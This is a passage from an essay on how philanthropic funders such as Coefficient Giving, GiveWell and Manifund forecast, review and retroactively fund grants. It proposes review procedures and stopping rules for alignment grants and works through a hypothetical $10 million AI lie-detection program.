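Coefficient Giving has a better record of what it expected, because its staff began writing down numerical forecasts in early 2016. A grant investigator might write that there is an 80% chance the foundation will want to renew a grant, or a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the work "very good" after two years. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed these forecasts across all the foundation's causes.

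By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due. They had scored 743 as true or false, marked 115 as impossible to assess and not yet scored the other 487. Most of their probabilities were about right. For instance, events they thought 70% to 80% likely happened slightly less than 70% of the time. Events they thought more than 90% likely happened only a little over half the time, but there were just eight of those.

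Prieto also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The foundation scored 0.217, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Staff therefore knew roughly how uncertain they were but were not very good at predicting which grants would meet their targets. Most had spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast.

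The people who made the forecasts usually scored them too, so they could resolve unclear cases in their own favor. An investigator who wants a grant approved has a reason to sound confident. A forecast about hiring or renewal can come true even if nobody learns anything from the research.

GiveWell had results for 198 of the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, according to its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Some of the others depended on analyses that its staff had not finished by the due date. GiveWell also found that its staff and the organisations it funds often underestimated how long things would take.

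### Larger grants and faster decisions

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a similar study of its technical AI safety grants, or a review of what it learned from them. It now has much more spending to review. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

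Making grants quickly is reasonable if powerful AI may arrive within a few years, but it leaves less time to write down what each grant should achieve. The largest example is the $160 million that Coefficient Giving awarded to Resolution, a new alignment organisation that several former MIRI researchers have joined. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a guaranteed $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and the need for computing power. Neither condition concerns research results. Resolution aims to speed up progress on alignment "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". That is an honest aim for a risky bet, but almost any outcome could satisfy it. A later reviewer will need to know which obstacles Resolution expected to find and how surprising they would be.

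Manifund gives individual "regrantors" budgets to spend on projects they choose. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reviews its AI safety grants since 2023 and lists impressive successes, including early money for interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use. Manifund picked the list partly by asking an AI model to rank its past grants, and published it while raising money for the next round. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of a hits-based program. This is true if they are worth more than the whole program cost, but a funder that wants to choose better next time also has to study the grants left off the list.

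### What GiveWell learned by looking back

GiveWell's reviews are a more useful model, even though they concern health programs. Two or three years after making a grant, GiveWell staff redo the original cost-effectiveness estimate using what they have learned since. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) compares two grants with very different results. GiveWell had expected a $17 million grant for childhood vaccination in Nigeria to prevent 4,300 deaths and now puts the figure at 7,900, mainly because each child cost about $20 to enrol instead of $40. It had expected a vitamin A program to prevent 2,200 deaths and now expects about 450.

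Twelve days after publishing these reviews, GiveWell found that its estimate of the deaths prevented by all its vaccination grants was too low by almost half. It corrected the page and explained the mistake. Its main conclusion still held, but errors like this are why a funder should have someone else check a review before acting on it.

The most relevant case for alignment is a charity's program that put chlorine dispensers beside wells and other water points. GiveWell had expected about half of the people nearby to use them. A separate study it funded found far lower use than the charity's own monitoring suggested, and further checks put use at about a third of what GiveWell had expected. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) explains that the charity's monitoring plan was sound but the data collectors had not followed it. An alignment funder that relies on a team's own account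 of its experiments could make the same mistake.

GiveWell also separates events that it could have predicted from those it could not. It blames itself for failing to expect that a presidential election would delay a vaccine program in Kenya, but not for failing to expect that Covid-19 would delay a pneumonia program in Tanzania. For an alignment grant made today, the release of a much better AI model is more like the election, because the funder could reasonably expect it.

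### A review procedure for alignment grants

A good review depends mostly on what the funder writes down before the grant begins. The table combines lessons from the failed bets with practices that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving already use.

| When | What the funder records |
|---|---|
| Before the grant | Forecasts, the decision the result should inform, a baseline and a stopping rule |
| At the close | Full cost, outputs, type of failure and the revised probability that the idea is right |
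| One year later | Who has used the work, and which plans have changed |
| Three years later | The same again, and whether later research has changed the verdict |

The forecasts should include the chance that the idea is right and the chance that the project would detect it if it is. Without both numbers, a reviewer cannot work out how much a failure should count against the idea. Forecasts about hiring and deadlines are still useful, mainly for learning how well a team executes. Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Three forecasts for each would come to 678 a year, nearly as many as the whole foundation had scored in total by 2022.

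The decision, such as "whether we fund a larger version next June", should have an owner and a date. The baseline should be the best simple method available, because Redwood's attack tool and sparse autoencoders both looked better before anyone compared them with a simple method.

#### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is a condition, written down in advance, for ending or changing a project. For example, a team might agree to stop if its method has not beaten the baseline on at least two of four models after a year. ARIA had no such rule for its machine-learning track, and its programme director did not realise he could still cancel until a colleague suggested it.

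A rule also helps people ignore money already spent. If a team has used half of a $10 million grant and missed its target, the question is whether the remaining $5 million is worth spending, whatever the first $5 million achieved.

Too many checks can stop a good project. If a sound approach has a 10% chance of missing any one target through bad luck, four independent checks would stop it 34% of the time. One or two checks are usually enough, and the stopping rule should let the team finish a fair test first, because funders learn very little from a project that ends before testing its idea.

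A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said that tying payments to specific criteria could easily double the work of evaluating an application. The extra work is a good reason not to set such criteria for a $40,000 grant, but it is hardly a reason to avoid them for a $160 million grant.

### A $10 million program, worked through

Suppose a funder gives $10 million to a team that has a new way to detect when an AI model is lying. The baseline is a linear probe. If the method works, the funder plans to spend another $35 million turning it into a tool for AI companies. That tool would do as much good as $100 million of the funder's typical grants.

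Before the program begins, the funder gives the method a 40% chance of working. It thinks the team's test would succeed 75% of the time if the method works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Without the test, the funder would go ahead with the $35 million grant, because 40% of $100 million is $40 million, which is more than the grant. The test has a 67% chance of failing. After a failure, the method would have only a 15% chance of working, and going ahead would lose $20.1 million on average. The test is therefore worth 0.67 × $20.1 million, or about $13.5 million, so the funder is right to pay $10 million for it.

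The method then loses to the linear probe on three of four models. The team follows its stopping rule, closes three months early and returns $1 million. The team also used $1 million of donated computing power, so the full cost is still $10 million. An outside engineer reruns the code and finds bad labels in the data for one of the models, so the test was probably weaker than the funder had thought. The funder drops its plan for the $35 million grant.

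A reviewer now has to estimate how good the test was, and whether the funder would have made the larger grant without it. The plan said it would, but the plan could have changed. A year later, another team says the result led it to drop a similar project. After three years, several groups have saved time by using the original team's test data.

| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test would have detected a working method | 50% | 65% | 75% |
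| Chance that the method works, given the failure | 26% | 20% | 15% |
| Loss avoided by not making the $35m grant | $9.0m | $15.3m | $20.1m |
| Chance that the funder would otherwise have made it | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Value of the funder's changed decision | $4.5m | $10.7m | $18.1m |
| Other team's changed plans | $0 | $1m | $2m |
| Reuse of the test data | $0.3m | $0.6m | $1m |
| Total value | $4.8m | $12.3m | $21.1m |

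The program was probably worth its $10 million, but the range is wide enough that it may not have been. The extremes are unlikely, since each assumes that every estimate was wrong in the same direction. The reviewer can also give a threshold that someone could check. If the other best guesses are right, the program was proportionate as long as the funder had at least a 55% chance of making the larger grant without it. Budgets and emails from the time might show whether the chance was that high.

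The verdict also depends on how much a working method would be worth. If it were worth $150 million instead of $100 million, the best guess would fall to $5.4 million, because abandoning a method that might still work would be a costlier mistake. The funder should therefore write down what a working method would be worth before the program begins, when nobody knows which figure would make the result look good.

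### Who should judge?

The funder's staff know why they made the grant and can get answers from the team, but they are judging their own decision. Outsiders are more independent but often know too little about the grants, as Sempere did. Conflicts of interest are also common in such a small field, and Sempere had to leave out five of the 28 grants he considered, which made up almost a fifth of the money.

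Rival researchers are the most likely to notice a weak baseline or a missing experiment. They may also be competing for the same grants, so a funder should use them as critics and leave the verdict to others. Staff could collect the records, a rival could write the strongest criticism, and the funded team could reply. Two outside experts could then make separate estimates before discussing them. If they disagree, the funder should publish both estimates, since an average would hide the disagreement.

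#### What a review costs

People discussing the Long-Term Future Fund suggested spending between 2% and 8% of its budget on evaluation. For the invented program, 2% would be $200,000, enough for about five months of one person's time at Arb Research's figure of $500,000 a year. For $1 billion of grants, 2% would pay for 40 full-time reviewers for a year, more than half as many people as Coefficient Giving has working on AI safety.

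A large funder could instead review every grant above $10 million and a random sample of the rest. AI also makes reviews cheaper. GiveWell used Claude to help estimate the effect of mosquito nets on child deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo, an analysis it had previously lacked the staff to attempt, though people still had to check the work. The main obstacle may be staff time rather than money. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as its tightest limit, and reviewing old grants leaves less of it for new ones.

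#### Will researchers play safe?

Researchers who expect a harsh review may propose projects that are certain to produce something. A funder can reduce this risk by judging teams on whether they ran a fair test and reported it honestly. The original forecast also helps, because failure doesn't reflect badly on a team if the funder gave its project a 10% chance of success.

Forecasts can also show that a funder has become too cautious. Sempere was disappointed by what he called a success rate of 30% to 40%, while one reader thought the results were so good that the fund should have taken more risks. Neither could show who was right, because the fund had not said how many successes it expected. If a funder gives its bets a 20% chance of success and 60% of them succeed, it is either choosing safer projects than it intended or forecasting poorly.

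Public reviews put more pressure on individuals than on organisations. A funder could publish full reviews of large programs but only totals and general lessons for small personal grants, which would protect the people Sempere was worried about.

### Paying for results afterwards

Retroactive funding avoids some of these problems by rewarding work after people can see what it achieved. An early donor pays for a project, and a larger funder later repays that donor, perhaps with a profit, if the project turns out well. Early donors then have a reason to look for good projects that others have missed, and the larger funder does not have to predict which ones will succeed.

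Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) illustrates the idea with Timaeus, an alignment research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in 2023, out of about $600,000 the group raised that year. Manifund calculates that if Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant, the early donations have grown 53-fold and Manifund's own share would be worth $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regrants.

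This was a thought experiment, and its result depends on generous assumptions. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, Manifund's share would be worth less than $5.2 million. The calculation also ignores dilution, which shrinks an early investor's share of a company as later investors buy in. If donors had received 20% of Timaeus in each of the three following years, Manifund's share would be worth about $3.9 million. More importantly, a large grant is a cost to the funder. Resolution's funding shows that Coefficient Giving has high hopes for its research, which had barely begun when the grant was announced.

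Some funders already use a simpler version. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks from AI, lets selected people make quick "speculation grants" and can repay their budgets after its main funding round. Lightcone Commons, a newer fund, apparently plans something similar. One of Manifund's readers suggested that Coefficient Giving should also repay small donors who back a project before it does. Some donors avoid projects they expect Coefficient Giving to fund, and repayment would give them a reason to fund those projects sooner.

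These arrangements show that repayment is practical, but not that it leads to better research. Showing that would require comparing the projects it attracts with those that ordinary grants support. A funder could take a group of similar proposals, give a random half ordinary grants, and promise to repay early donors to the other half. Three years later, reviewers who did not know which projects were in which group could compare the results.

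Repaying donors when a project wins a later grant rewards them for guessing what a large funder will like. It also gives them little reason to worry about harm, since a donor who backs a dangerous project loses only the original donation. Donors to the failed lie detector would get nothing, because it raised no more money. A funder that instead paid for research that changed decisions might value that failure at about $12 million, but it would first have to carry out the same review.
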